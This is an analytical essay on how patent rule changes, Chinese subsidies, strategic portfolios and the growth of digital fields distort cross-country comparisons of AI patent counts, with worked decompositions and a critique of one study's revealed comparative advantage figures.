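In January 2019 the patent office told examiners to accept a claim containing an abstract idea if the claim put the idea to a practical use, although no court had changed the law. Toole and Pairolero estimate that this cut the eligibility rejection rate in the affected classes by 11.6 percentage points, more than twice the increase after Alice. An April 2018 office memo had already cut the rate by 1.6 points. In the most affected technologies, it fell from about 35% in April 2018 to under 20% in early 2019, according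 to Mondaq's *USPTO Reports Sharp Drop in 101/Alice Rejections Following Recent Initiatives* (2020). National Law Review reports that differences between examiners shrank by 44% within a year.

The law professor Dennis Crouch compiled a longer series from several million rejections issued since 2010. In *Sixteen Years of §101*, Crouch (2026) found that, in the units that examine business methods, 30–40% of rejection letters raised eligibility before Alice, about 90% afterwards and about 50% after the 2019 guidance. The rate then rose gradually to the high 50s, though the guidance had not changed and applicants had not moved into riskier technologies. Crouch thinks the main reason was a change of directors at the patent office.

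These percentages are approximate. Three weeks after publishing them, Crouch (2026) reported in *Revisiting Sixteen Years of §101 After a Data Correction* that some rejections were missing from the data, including those in the longest letters.

An analyst who looks for breaks in a patent series only at the dates of famous court cases will miss one break and expect another that did not happen. In 2012, Mayo set out the same test as Alice but hardly changed what examiners did. The largest fall in rejections followed a patent office document that is little known outside patent law.

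### AI inventions after Desjardins

The latest American change concerns AI directly. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned a Google application for a way to train a model on one task after another without losing its earlier skills, a loss engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The patent office's appeal board had rejected the claims on its own initiative as abstract mathematics. On 26 September 2025, a review panel under the new director, John Squires, threw out that rejection, calling it "troubling", according to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025).

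The panel agreed that the claims contained mathematics but held that they improved how the model itself worked, reducing storage and simplifying the system. In December the office added the decision to its manual for examiners. Kim (2025) told examiners in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP* that the additions announced no new practice. *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* notes that Google still had no patent because the claims also stood rejected as obvious.

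The office made two other changes in 2025. It told examiners to reject a claim as ineligible only when they think it is more than 50% likely to be ineligible (Dykema, *AI and Software Patents in 2025*). It also encouraged applicants to submit sworn evidence that their invention is a technical improvement (Law360, 2026).

The appeal board responded quickly by overturning more eligibility rejections. Crouch reports in *PTAB Doubles Section 101 Reversal Rate Under Director Squires* (2026) that the share overturned rose from 8–12% to 18% in October 2025 and 29% in November. Borella and DeGroft (2026) found that the board upheld 88.3% of these rejections in the first three quarters of 2025 and 75.4% in the fourth.

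Examiners had barely changed their practice by early 2026. Crouch attributes the contrast with 2019 to the office's approach, since examiners respond more to training and structured guidance than to appeal decisions and directors' speeches. Only a small share of applications reach the appeal board, so Desjardins had probably added few AI grants by then. The decision may have encouraged companies to file more, but applications first filed after it will not generally become public until spring 2027.

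The courts have not followed the office. In September 2026 the Federal Circuit reversed a lower court and held that claims on calculating profitability were ineligible (Esfandiari, *CAFC Finds Profitability-Calculation Patent Claims Ineligible*, 2026). On 16 November the Supreme Court declined to hear two challenges to the Federal Circuit's approach (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*, 2026). The office could therefore grant more AI patents while the number that would survive a lawsuit stays the same.

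### The same invention in Europe and China

The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". In practice, a claim avoids this exclusion if it mentions a computer, but when the EPO judges whether the invention is obvious, it counts only the features that help solve a technical problem. Using a neural network to detect irregular heartbeats solves a technical problem under this test, while sorting documents by their text does not. Because the EPO rejects most weak software claims as obvious, comparing patent offices by their eligibility rejections would make it look more lenient than it is.

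The two offices could treat the Korean company's method for shrinking neural networks quite differently. The Desjardins panel counted reduced storage as a technical improvement. In 2022 an EPO appeal board considered a Mitsubishi Electric application for a neural network with fewer connections. It decided that saving memory was not a technical effect in itself, because the smaller network is a different network and does not learn in the same way. At the EPO, the Korean company would probably need to tie its method to particular hardware or to a technical use. If it failed to do so, the invention would appear as an AI patent in American data and a refused application in European data.

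China's examination guidelines also require a technical solution to a technical problem, but the office has relaxed them in steps. Since 2017 it has accepted business methods that have technical features. Since 2020 examiners have had to consider an algorithm together with the technical features it works with, and since 2024 they have accepted some algorithms that improve a computer's internal performance. The office tightened other rules in January 2026. Applicants now have to describe an AI model in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and examiners check whether the invention's use of data is lawful and ethical.

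Fang and colleagues treat examination in the United States and China as broadly comparable. This may be fair for novelty, but the two countries changed their rules on software patents in different years. The AI share of Chinese grants rose from 3% in 2014 to 20.5% in 2023, while the American share rose from 15% to 21.2%. China's looser rules could account for some of its catch-up, but nobody has measured their effect as Toole and Pairolero measured the effect of the Alice decision.

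### Subsidies and targets in China

Shanghai began paying part of the cost of patent applications in 1999, and by 2007 nearly every province had a similar programme. The firm in the earlier example had 100 projects and filed 60 applications when each patent cost $40,000. If the government pays the whole cost, the firm will file all 100, two thirds more, and the additional patents are the ones it values least.

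National targets also put pressure on local officials to raise patent counts. China's plan for 2011 to 2015 called for 3.3 invention patents per 10,000 people, and the next plan called for 12. Companies have a tax incentive as well, because they need intellectual property to qualify as high-tech enterprises, which pay 15% corporate tax instead of 25%.

Sceptics conclude that Chinese patent counts reflect government policy as much as invention. In 2015 Jianwei Dang and Kazuyuki Motohashi matched patents to survey data on Chinese industrial firms and found that subsidies had raised patent counts by more than 30%, with signs that they also encouraged narrower claims. In 2017 Albert Hu, Peng Zhang and Lijing Zhao reported that Chinese firms' patents had become less closely related to their research spending and productivity.

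Citation data support the same conclusion. One measure gives more weight to citations from important patents and adjusts for patent age. By this measure, China's patents overtook America's in total around 2018, but the average American patent still scored far higher than the average Chinese one in every major technology group, including software.

However, Dang and Motohashi found that patent counts still correlated with firms' research spending and financial results. Inflated counts can show which firms do more research if the inflation is similar across firms.

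Fang and colleagues offer a more favourable reading. They reason that private companies would not build on patents from universities and state-owned firms if those patents were filed only to please officials. Their evidence is the AI citation scores discussed earlier, 0.533 for the state sector and 0.467 for other private firms. However, the state-sector score is below 0.667, the value that would mean no preference.

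Comparing AI with other technologies is more informative. Outside AI, the state sector's combined score is 0.494 and private firms' is 0.506. Most of the difference between AI and non-AI scores comes from state-owned firms, which score 0.321 in AI and 0.287 elsewhere, while universities score about the same in both. State-owned firms' AI patents are therefore somewhat more useful to private companies, relative to the alternatives, than state-owned firms' other patents.

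These findings are compatible because subsidies mostly add weak patents, while the citations go largely to the better ones. If a university had 50 useful patents and 50 worthless ones, private firms would cite the useful ones, but the university's score per patent would still be low because the average includes all 100.

Growth in filings abroad is also evidence that policy did not create the whole boom in Chinese patenting. Applications to the Chinese office roughly doubled between 2013 and 2023, according to WIPO, while Chinese applications abroad rose 4.2-fold. Subsidies complicate this comparison too, because the central government helped pay for foreign filings from 2009.

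### What happened when the subsidies ended

In January 2021 the Chinese patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June, and to cut payments for granted patents by at least a quarter each year until they ended in 2025. The national plan for 2021 to 2025 replaced the old target with one for "high-value" patents, such as those with foreign counterparts or those kept in force for more than ten years.

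Applications to the Chinese patent office did not drop after the middle of 2021, which suggests that subsidies were no longer the main reason for filing. The office received 1.68 million applications in 2023, 3.6% more than the year before, and 1.8 million in 2024. Companies may have been filing for commercial reasons by then, or other incentives, such as the lower tax rate, may have been enough. The figures therefore rule out only the strongest version of the sceptical argument, that filings depended on direct payments.

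The office also acted against what it calls abnormal applications, which include copied, fabricated or needlessly split ones. In 2021 it flagged about 815,000 applications, and applicants withdrew most of them. The flagged applications were of all types, including utility models, a lesser right that offices grant without full examination. Grants of utility models fell by about a quarter in 2023. Since January 2024 the office's rules have required every application to rest on real inventive work.

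If an owner withdraws an application before publication, it still counts in the total that the office received, but it never appears in data broken down by technology. This clean-up can therefore reduce the number of published AI applications while the total received keeps growing.

### Patents held for bargaining

Companies also file more when their rivals do. Suppose two chip makers each own 1,000 patents that the other might infringe. They can agree not to sue each other, with neither paying the other. If one then gets to 2,000 patents, it can demand a payment, so the other has a reason to catch up even if neither has had a new idea.

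Bronwyn Hall and Rosemarie Ziedonis found this pattern among American semiconductor firms. Between 1982 and 1992, as courts became friendlier to patent owners, the number of patents per dollar of research roughly doubled, although managers in the industry rated patents among the less effective ways to profit from an invention. Software patents fit the pattern too. Most belong to manufacturers, mainly in industries known for such portfolios, and Bessen and Hunt found that firms patenting more software tended to spend less on research relative to their size.

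A single company can have a large effect on a national count. Without SoftBank, Japan would have had about 850 generative AI patent families published in 2025 instead of 3,835. Weighting patents by citations reduces this problem if nobody cites the extra patents, but companies with large portfolios often cite their own earlier patents, so self-citations are worth excluding too.

### Applications drafted with AI

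Language models can now turn an engineer's notes into a patent description and claims, work that lawyers charge thousands of dollars for. This should increase applications for the same reason a subsidy does. In the example above, cutting the cost of a patent from $40,000 to $35,000 would increase filings by 8%, from 60 to 65.

The totals do not yet show a general jump. Worldwide applications grew by 2.7% in 2023, 4.9% in 2024 and 6% in 2025, as one would expect if drafting tools were starting to matter, but the changes varied by country. Applicants from the United States, where the tools were available early, filed about 502,000 applications in 2024 and 489,766 in 2025. German filings also fell slightly, while Japanese filings rose by about 11%. Cheaper drafting, available in all three countries, is unlikely to explain such different changes, though it may have kept the American decline from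 being larger.

There is little direct evidence of whether AI has increased patent filings because the USPTO does not generally require applicants to say whether they used AI to write an application. Researchers could look for words that became much more common after ChatGPT's release, as they have already done with scientific papers. This would show how many applications AI helped to write, but not whether it increased the number filed, since a lawyer may use AI to write the same 50 applications faster. A better test would be whether filings rose fastest among small companies and lone inventors, for whom the lawyer's bill is the main obstacle. If AI increased filings, they should also have risen more in software, where a description may be enough, than in drugs, where applicants usually need laboratory results.

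AI may also do more of the inventing. American law still requires a human inventor, and in November 2025 the USPTO confirmed that it regards AI systems as tools that inventors use. Patent counts would therefore miss inventions that no human conceived.

### Checks for a change in the rules

The Alice example combines two checks, a test for a break at the date of a rule change and a comparison of affected and unaffected fields. Several other checks use data that are easy to obtain.

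Companies file many inventions at both the USPTO and the EPO, so analysts can compare how the two offices treat the same patent families. If the USPTO's grant rate for those families rises after it changes its guidance and the EPO's does not, the guidance is the likely cause. This method covers only inventions filed at both offices, which leaves out most Chinese filings.

**Grant rates.** If an office grants 500 of 1,000 applications one year and 550 of 1,500 the next, its grant rate falls from 50% to 37%. The extra 500 applications produced only 50 more patents, so most of them were probably weak. But stricter examination could also have lowered the rate.

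Grant rates also depend on whether analysts group applications by filing date or by decision date (Crouch 2026, *The Real-Time View*). Grouping by filing month gives a cleaner rate, but those applications take two to four years to resolve. Grouping by decision date gives a current rate, about 75% in early 2026, but it mixes applications of different ages and can rise simply because examiners are deciding the easier ones.

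Renewal rates can help show whether a subsidy or filing campaign brought in patents of little value, because owners should let more of those patents lapse when fees come due. The first US renewal fee is due three and a half years after grant, so this check does not yet work for US AI patents granted in 2024 and 2025. Some local governments in China also helped pay renewal fees, which makes old patents there look more valuable than they were.

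**Inventions filed abroad.** Restricting the count to patent families that cover at least two countries removes most filings made only for a domestic subsidy or target. For China, PCT applications alone are a weak filter, partly because governments subsidised them too. Counting the foreign offices where applicants went on to pursue a patent is stricter, but it makes the count depend on those offices' rules. A Chinese software invention may drop out, for example, because the EPO considers it too abstract.

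## Comparing countries as patenting shifts to digital fields

Software filings can jump because of a court ruling, a subsidy or a real increase in digital inventions. Some countries patent far more software than others, so the jump also changes countries' shares of all patents. A country can therefore rise or fall in an overall ranking even if its share of patents within each field stays the same. Economists call this the composition effect.

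### Splitting a change in a country's share

A country's share of world patents, S, is an average of its shares in each field, weighted by the size of the field:

S = Σ w × s

Here w is a field's share of all the world's patents, s is the country's share of the patents in that field, and Σ is the sum over all fields.

Suppose the world produces 100 digital patents and 900 others in one year, and 400 digital patents and 900 others some years later. In both years, country A holds 40% of the digital patents and 20% of the others, while country B holds 10% and 25%.

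| | World | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital patents, early | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| Other patents, early | 900 | 180 | 225 |
| **Total, early** | 1,000 | 220 | 235 |
| Digital patents, late | 400 | 160 | 40 |
| Other patents, late | 900 | 180 | 225 |
| **Total, late** | 1,300 | 340 | 265 |

B leads at first, with 23.5% of the total to A's 22.0%. A later leads with 26.2% to B's 20.4%, even though each country's share within each field stays the same.

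With only two fields, the composition effect is the change in the weight of digital patents multiplied by the difference between a country's share of digital patents and its share of other patents. The weight of digital patents rises by 20.8 percentage points, from 10% to 30.8%. Country A therefore gains 20.8 × (40% − 20%), or 4.2 points, while country B loses 3.1 points. A country with the same share in every field would have no composition effect, however fast digital patenting grew.

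Usually the shares inside fields change too. Suppose A slips from 40% to 35% of digital patents while the field grows. It ends up with 320 patents, or 24.6% of the total, which is still a rise even though A lost ground in one field and gained it in none. This formula separates the two effects:

ΔS = Σ (Δw × average s) + Σ (average w × Δs)

Δ is the change between the two years, and the averages are over the same two years. The Δw term is the composition effect, here +3.6 points. The Δs term is the effect of changing shares within fields, here −1.0 points.

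Instead of averaging the two years' weights, a decomposition can use either year's. A loses 0.5 points from its slip in digital patents with the early weights, because digital was then a small field, and 1.5 points with the late weights. Both results are legitimate, so a published decomposition needs to include its weights.

### Fields, citations and the size of the effect

The split between changes within fields and changes in the mix of fields also depends on how finely the analyst divides technology. Suppose there are 100 digital patents, 20 in AI and 80 in networking, and country C holds 10% of the AI patents and half of the networking patents, or 42 in all. If AI patents grow to 120 and C's share of each field stays the same, C will have 52 of 200 digital patents. An analyst who treats digital technology as one field will report that C's share of it fell from 42% to 26%. Separating AI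 from networking shows that this decline came entirely from the growth of AI, where C's share is lower.

Raw citation weights can reverse a ranking even when no field grows. If digital patents in the early year receive 10 citations each and other patents receive 4, A scores 1,120 and B scores 1,000, although B has more patents. Normalising citations by field restores B's lead of 235 to 220. In the late year, raw citations would put A ahead by 2,320 to 1,300, because A benefits from both the number of digital patents and their higher citation rate.

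In real data the effect builds up slowly. Digital communication, the largest field, grew from 10.5% to 11.1% of PCT applications in 2025, according to WIPO. Even a country with 40% of that field and 20% of everything else would have gained only 0.12 percentage points of total share. Green technologies are also growing. Xinhua reports that applications in them rose by 8.8% in 2024 to about 613,000, with energy storage the largest group. A country that is weak in software but strong in batteries may lose share as digital fields grow but gain share from the growth in green technologies.

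Brad Chattergoon and William Kerr made a similar split for American cities in *Winner Takes All?*. Software had grown to about half of US patents, and inventors in a few technology centres, such as the San Francisco area, produced a large share of them. Those centres also gained share outside software, at the expense of the five largest cities of 1980. Non-software patenting was stable in most other cities, so much of their apparent decline came from the shift in patenting towards software.

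### Software and the decline of Japan's IT industry

A shift towards software can also change who succeeds in a hardware field. In *Going Soft*, Arora, Branstetter and Drev use such a shift to explain why Japan's IT industry fell behind America's in the 1990s.

They first tested whether hardware inventions had come to depend more on software. They identified 106,379 IT patents granted in the US between 1983 and 2004 that mentioned "software" or "computer program". They then measured how often other IT patents cited these software patents, adjusting for the growing number available to cite. An IT patent granted in 2003 was about three times as likely to cite a software patent as one granted in 1990. Japanese inventors cited software patents much less than others did, and the gap widened.

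In the final version of Arora, Branstetter and Drev's paper, IT patents of the 1990s are 9.42 times as likely to cite software as earlier ones. This figure should be treated with care, because the 2010 draft put it at 1.34 for a slightly different period. The rise from year to year is similar in both versions and is the safer evidence.

They then compared 133 American and 77 Japanese listed companies, leaving out software publishers such as Microsoft because Japan had few listed equivalents. Between 1983 and 1988, Japanese companies obtained 70% more patents than American ones for the same research spending, but between 2000 and 2004 they obtained 20% fewer.

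Japanese companies lost ground in the sectors that relied most on software. They fell behind in semiconductors and computer hardware, where they had started ahead, but were catching up in electronics, where software mattered least. Japan's slump after 1990 and the strong yen do not easily explain this pattern, because they should have hurt electronics at least as much.

Arora, Branstetter and Drev tested several other explanations by removing the companies or patents each one involved, and the results did not change. They dropped American companies that went public after Netscape's 1995 stock offering, owners of important technical standards, and university patents along with the company patents that cited them. They also dropped NEC, which dominated the Japanese personal computer market until IBM-compatible machines could handle Japanese text.

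American companies do not seem to have pulled ahead simply because the courts had made software easier to patent. The results were very similar when the team counted only IT patents that were not software. Stock prices also suggest that the American lead reflected more than this legal change. By the late 1990s investors valued American companies' research more highly than Japanese companies' research, and the gap disappeared once the team accounted for how much software each company's patents involved.

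Because the data include only patents granted by the end of 2006, truncation makes the results for the last few years less certain. If the patent office took longer to process one country's applications, the gap between countries in those years would be distorted. But Japan's relative decline had begun by 1989–93, too early for pending applications to explain it.

A decomposition by sector would record most of this as Japan losing share within semiconductors and hardware, with little composition effect, even though the cause was a shift towards software. The formula shows where a change appears in the figures, but analysts need other evidence to explain it. Japan likely lost share because it had a shortage of software engineers, since Japanese companies' research in the United States was much more software-intensive than their research at home.

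### Japan's shrinking share of filings

In August 2026, Nikkei reported that Japan's share of the world's patent applications had fallen from 25% to 8% in about 20 years. 观察者网's *中国第一，日本越来越没存在感* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story, attributes the fall to Japan's slow growth in generative AI and other fields that the United States and China lead. It ranks Japan fourth in core AI patents, behind China, the United States and South Korea.

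The growth of digital fields can explain only part of the 17-point fall in Japan's share. Even if computer technology, with its 13% of published applications, had not existed in 2005 and Japan had none of its patents in 2024, Japan's share would have dropped only from 25% to about 22%, or 3 of the 17 points. If digital fields had grown from nothing to a third of all patents and Japan had none of them, that would still account for only about half of the fall.

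The 8% figure also counts applications at Japan's patent office, whoever files them. The Japan Patent Office (JPO, 2026) publishes enough detail to test how much the figure depends on that choice.

| Japan's share of | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applications at all patent offices (received by the JPO) | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| The same, leaving out the Chinese office | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| Applications filed outside the applicant's home country (by Japanese residents) | 21.8% | 18.0% |

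Most of the recent decline in Japan's headline share comes from growth at the Chinese office, where applications rose from 1.1 million to 1.8 million. Excluding those applications, Japan's share fell by less than two points in nine years. Japan's own decline was steeper in the preceding period, as applications at the Japan Patent Office fell from about 420,000 in 2005 to 319,000 in 2015.

Japan also looks stronger when applications are counted by applicant. In 2024, according to WIPO, Japanese residents filed 237,169 applications at home and foreigners filed 69,686 there. Japanese residents also filed roughly 182,000 applications abroad, which brings their share of the world total to about 11%.

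Koichi Sumikura, a professor of science policy in Tokyo, told Nikkei that the falling numbers were not entirely bad because Japanese companies had begun to concentrate on better applications. He was more worried that the scientific knowledge behind the world's patents was increasingly coming from outside Japan. The JPO figures partly support his first point. Japanese residents received 124,000 patents abroad in 2015 and 122,000 in 2024, so the number of inventions they thought worth protecting elsewhere hardly declined. But patents granted to foreigners worldwide grew by about 31%, so the Japanese share of them fell from 26% to 19%.

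In 2025 the trend appeared to reverse. The JPO received 358,317 applications, almost 17% more than in 2024, according to preliminary data in *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), a joint publication of the five largest patent offices. *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, attributes the rise to a surge of more than 82,000 applications in December. The monthly average in 2024 was about 26,000, so December alone accounts for the whole year's increase. The fields of the December applications will generally stay unknown until mid-2027.

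SoftBank's influence on the Japanese figures is still growing. Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026) counts 252 published SoftBank applications in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 in the first part of 2026. Toyota, the largest Japanese applicant in 2024, had 5,825. About 88% of SoftBank's recent publications fall in G06Q, the code for computing in business and administration. In 2025 SoftBank also ran a student contest for ideas made with generative AI, and the rules transferred the rights in those ideas to the company.

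A decomposition for 2023 to 2025 would therefore show Japan gaining share within business computing, a change that analysts usually interpret as real progress. They should repeat the calculation without the largest applicant before drawing that conclusion.

### AI and the balance between the United States and China

The same method can show whether the growth of AI patenting helped China or the United States. The JPO lists the patents each large office granted, and Fang and colleagues estimate the share that concern AI. The table combines the grants for 2015 with the AI shares for 2014, the nearest year available.

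| | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI patents as a share of both offices' grants | 8% | 21% |
| Chinese office's share of AI patents | 19% | 74% |
| Chinese office's share of other patents | 58% | 75% |
| Chinese office's share of all patents | 55% | 75% |

The Chinese office's share rose by 20 points. Most of the rise came from gains in technologies other than AI, which added about 14 points, while gains within AI added about 8. The shift towards AI subtracted about 2 points, because the American office was relatively stronger in AI for most of the period.

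By 2023 the Chinese office's share of AI patents was almost the same as its share of other patents. If that continues, further growth in AI patenting will hardly change the balance between the two offices. Both offices' counts include foreign-owned patents, and China's also reflect the subsidies and rule changes described earlier.

The table uses the JPO's totals because those of Fang and colleagues look incomplete for the United States. They count 227,499 American grants in 2023, compared with 315,000 in the JPO's figures, which are based on WIPO statistics. If the missing patents resemble the others, the AI share of 21.2% is still about right, but the number of American AI patents was closer to 67,000 than 48,000. The ratio between the offices' AI patent counts would then be less than three to one.

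### Revealed comparative advantage and its denominator

To see how specialised a country is in AI, analysts often use revealed comparative advantage, an index that economists first applied to trade:

RCA = (AI share of the country's patents) / (AI share of the comparison group's patents)

A value above 1 means the country is more specialised in AI than the group. *Owning the Intelligence* reports 5.15 for the United States, where AI makes up 8.6% of patents, and 0.47 for China, where it makes up 1.5%.

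The study's comparison group must be the rest of the world, excluding the country itself, although the study defines it as the whole world. Dividing 1.5% by 0.47 gives an AI share of 3.2% for the group. If the study's roughly 414,000 AI patents with a known applicant were 3.2% of all patents, the world total would be about 13 million, but China alone has 14.65 million in the same data.

Comparing a country with a world total that includes it makes little difference for most countries, but China holds about 71% of all the patents in the data. China is therefore compared largely with itself, which pulls its index towards 1. It also affects other countries' results, because its many patents outside AI lower the AI share of any group that includes it. The table recalculates the index from the study's country totals.

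| | AI share of patents | Reported index | Against the whole world | Against the rest of the world without China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8.6% | 5.15 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| South Korea | 3.9% | 2.09 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Japan | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.4 |
| European Union | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| China | 1.5% | 0.47 | 0.75 | – |

Japan and the EU look close to average in AI specialisation when the comparison group includes China. Without China, they are about half as specialised as the average or less. A government that relied only on the reported 0.86 would underestimate this gap.

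The totals are a bigger weakness. Fang and colleagues count 5.4 million invention patents that the Chinese office granted from 2010 to 2023, to owners from every country. *Owning the Intelligence* uses a total of 14.65 million, nearly three times as many, which probably includes utility models. If its AI patents are all invention patents, the right denominator is about 5.4 million. AI would then make up about 4% of Chinese patents, and the index would be about 1.3. That would put China above the average of other countries instead of far below it.

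The American total looks too small. The study counts 933,528 patents with American applicants over 14 years, but the US office granted 2.9 million patents in the nine years from 2015 to 2023, and a little under half of its patents go to Americans. If the total were around 1.8 million, AI's share of American patents would fall from 8.6% to about 4.4%. The 4.4% is a lower limit, because about 17% of the study's AI patents have no applicant listed. If all of these were American, the share would be about 9%.

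These problems help explain why the study finds AI almost six times as common in American patents as in Chinese ones, while Fang and colleagues find nearly equal shares of 21.2% and 20.5%. The sources also use different rules for identifying AI patents, and one counts by office while the other counts by applicant. The nearly equal shares are for 2023 alone, after China had caught up. From 2010 to 2023, Fang and colleagues find average shares of 16.2% for the American office and 9.4% for the Chinese one. The United States was more specialised in AI for most of that period, but by much less than the reported indices indicate.

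The index is also unreliable for countries with few patents in the database. Liberia scores 3.19 with only seven AI patents. India scores 4.18 because the database contains only 15,256 Indian patents in total, but Xinhua reports that applicants from India filed 105,163 applications in 2025 alone.

### Europe's digital shortfall

The EU holds about 17% of non-AI patents outside China but only 9% of AI patents, based on the totals in *Owning the Intelligence*. The next table shows how each country's share of all patents outside China would change if AI's share of that total rose by 10 percentage points while each country's shares of AI and non-AI patents stayed the same.

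| | Share of AI patents | Share of other patents | Change in total share |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41% | 15% | +2.7 points |
| South Korea | 20% | 16% | +0.3 points |
| EU | 9% | 17% | −0.8 points |
| Japan | 19% | 36% | −1.8 points |

The study probably overstates the American gain because it undercounts American patents. Japan could lose more than the EU because its share of older technologies is much higher.

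Scores vary widely around Europe's average. Germany, which holds almost half of the EU's patents, scores 0.76, and Italy scores 0.42. Finland (1.62), Sweden (1.38) and the Netherlands (1.25) are all above 1. Ireland scores 4.52, one of the highest values anywhere, but more than half of its AI patents belong to Accenture, a global consulting company with its legal seat in Dublin.

In *EU Innovation Policy* (2024), Clemens Fuest, Daniel Gros, Jean Tirole and colleagues argue that Europe is stuck in a "middle technology trap". Its companies spend their research money on mature industries, above all cars, where further improvements bring smaller returns. In 2003 the three American companies with the largest research budgets were Ford, Pfizer and General Motors. By 2022 they were Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, while carmakers and their suppliers still led in the EU.

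The patent data partly fit this account. Manufacturers hold almost half of the EU's AI patents, compared with 23% worldwide, and the highest-ranked EU company, Philips, is 60th. But universities hold 18% of AI patents worldwide and less than 3% in the EU, which industrial specialisation does not obviously explain. Company age does not explain the gap either, since the average company with AI patents is 31 years old in both the EU and the United States.

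The Productivity Institute, a British research organisation, reported in July 2026 that slow growth occurs mostly within industries. If that holds for Europe, copying America's mix of industries would not close most of the gap. But Japan's experience in the 1990s shows that the two explanations, industry mix and slow growth within industries, can overlap. A carmaker that is slow to adopt software will look like a weak company in a mature industry, and a decomposition by industry will count its losses as a problem within the car industry.

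### Whether to remove the composition effect

Whether to remove the effect of the shift between fields depends on the question. A government that wants to know whether its engineers have improved should remove it, because the growth of a field elsewhere isn't evidence of their improvement. It can do this by calculating every year's share with the same field weights, much as a price index uses a fixed basket of goods. In the first example, B would then lead A by 23.5% to 22.0% in both years.

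A government that wants to know who will earn money from new technology should generally keep the effect of the shift to digital fields in its comparisons. If the world is buying more software, a country that is good at software has a real advantage. That advantage usually results from earlier decisions about training engineers, admitting foreign ones and funding research. Removing the effect would have hidden much of what went wrong for Japan's IT companies.

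This argument assumes that digital patents grew because digital invention did. In the example, A and B are level at 150 digital patents, and A leads above that. Suppose that 250 of the 400 digital patents exist only because a court relaxed the rules or a subsidy covered the fees, and that these extra patents were spread across countries in proportion to their other digital patents. Without them, the two countries would be level, so A's lead of 340 to 265 would be entirely due to policy.

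Data from outside the patent system can help show which case applies. If research spending, sales and the number of software engineers in the digital field have all grown about as fast as its patents, the new weights probably reflect real activity. If patents have grown much faster, analysts should be suspicious of the extra weight.

Most users of a ranking have several of these questions, so the safest table gives each country's actual share, its share at fixed weights, and its share in each large field. For A and B, it would show A ahead on current weights, B ahead on the old ones, and neither gaining share in either field. A note would explain why digital patents quadrupled.
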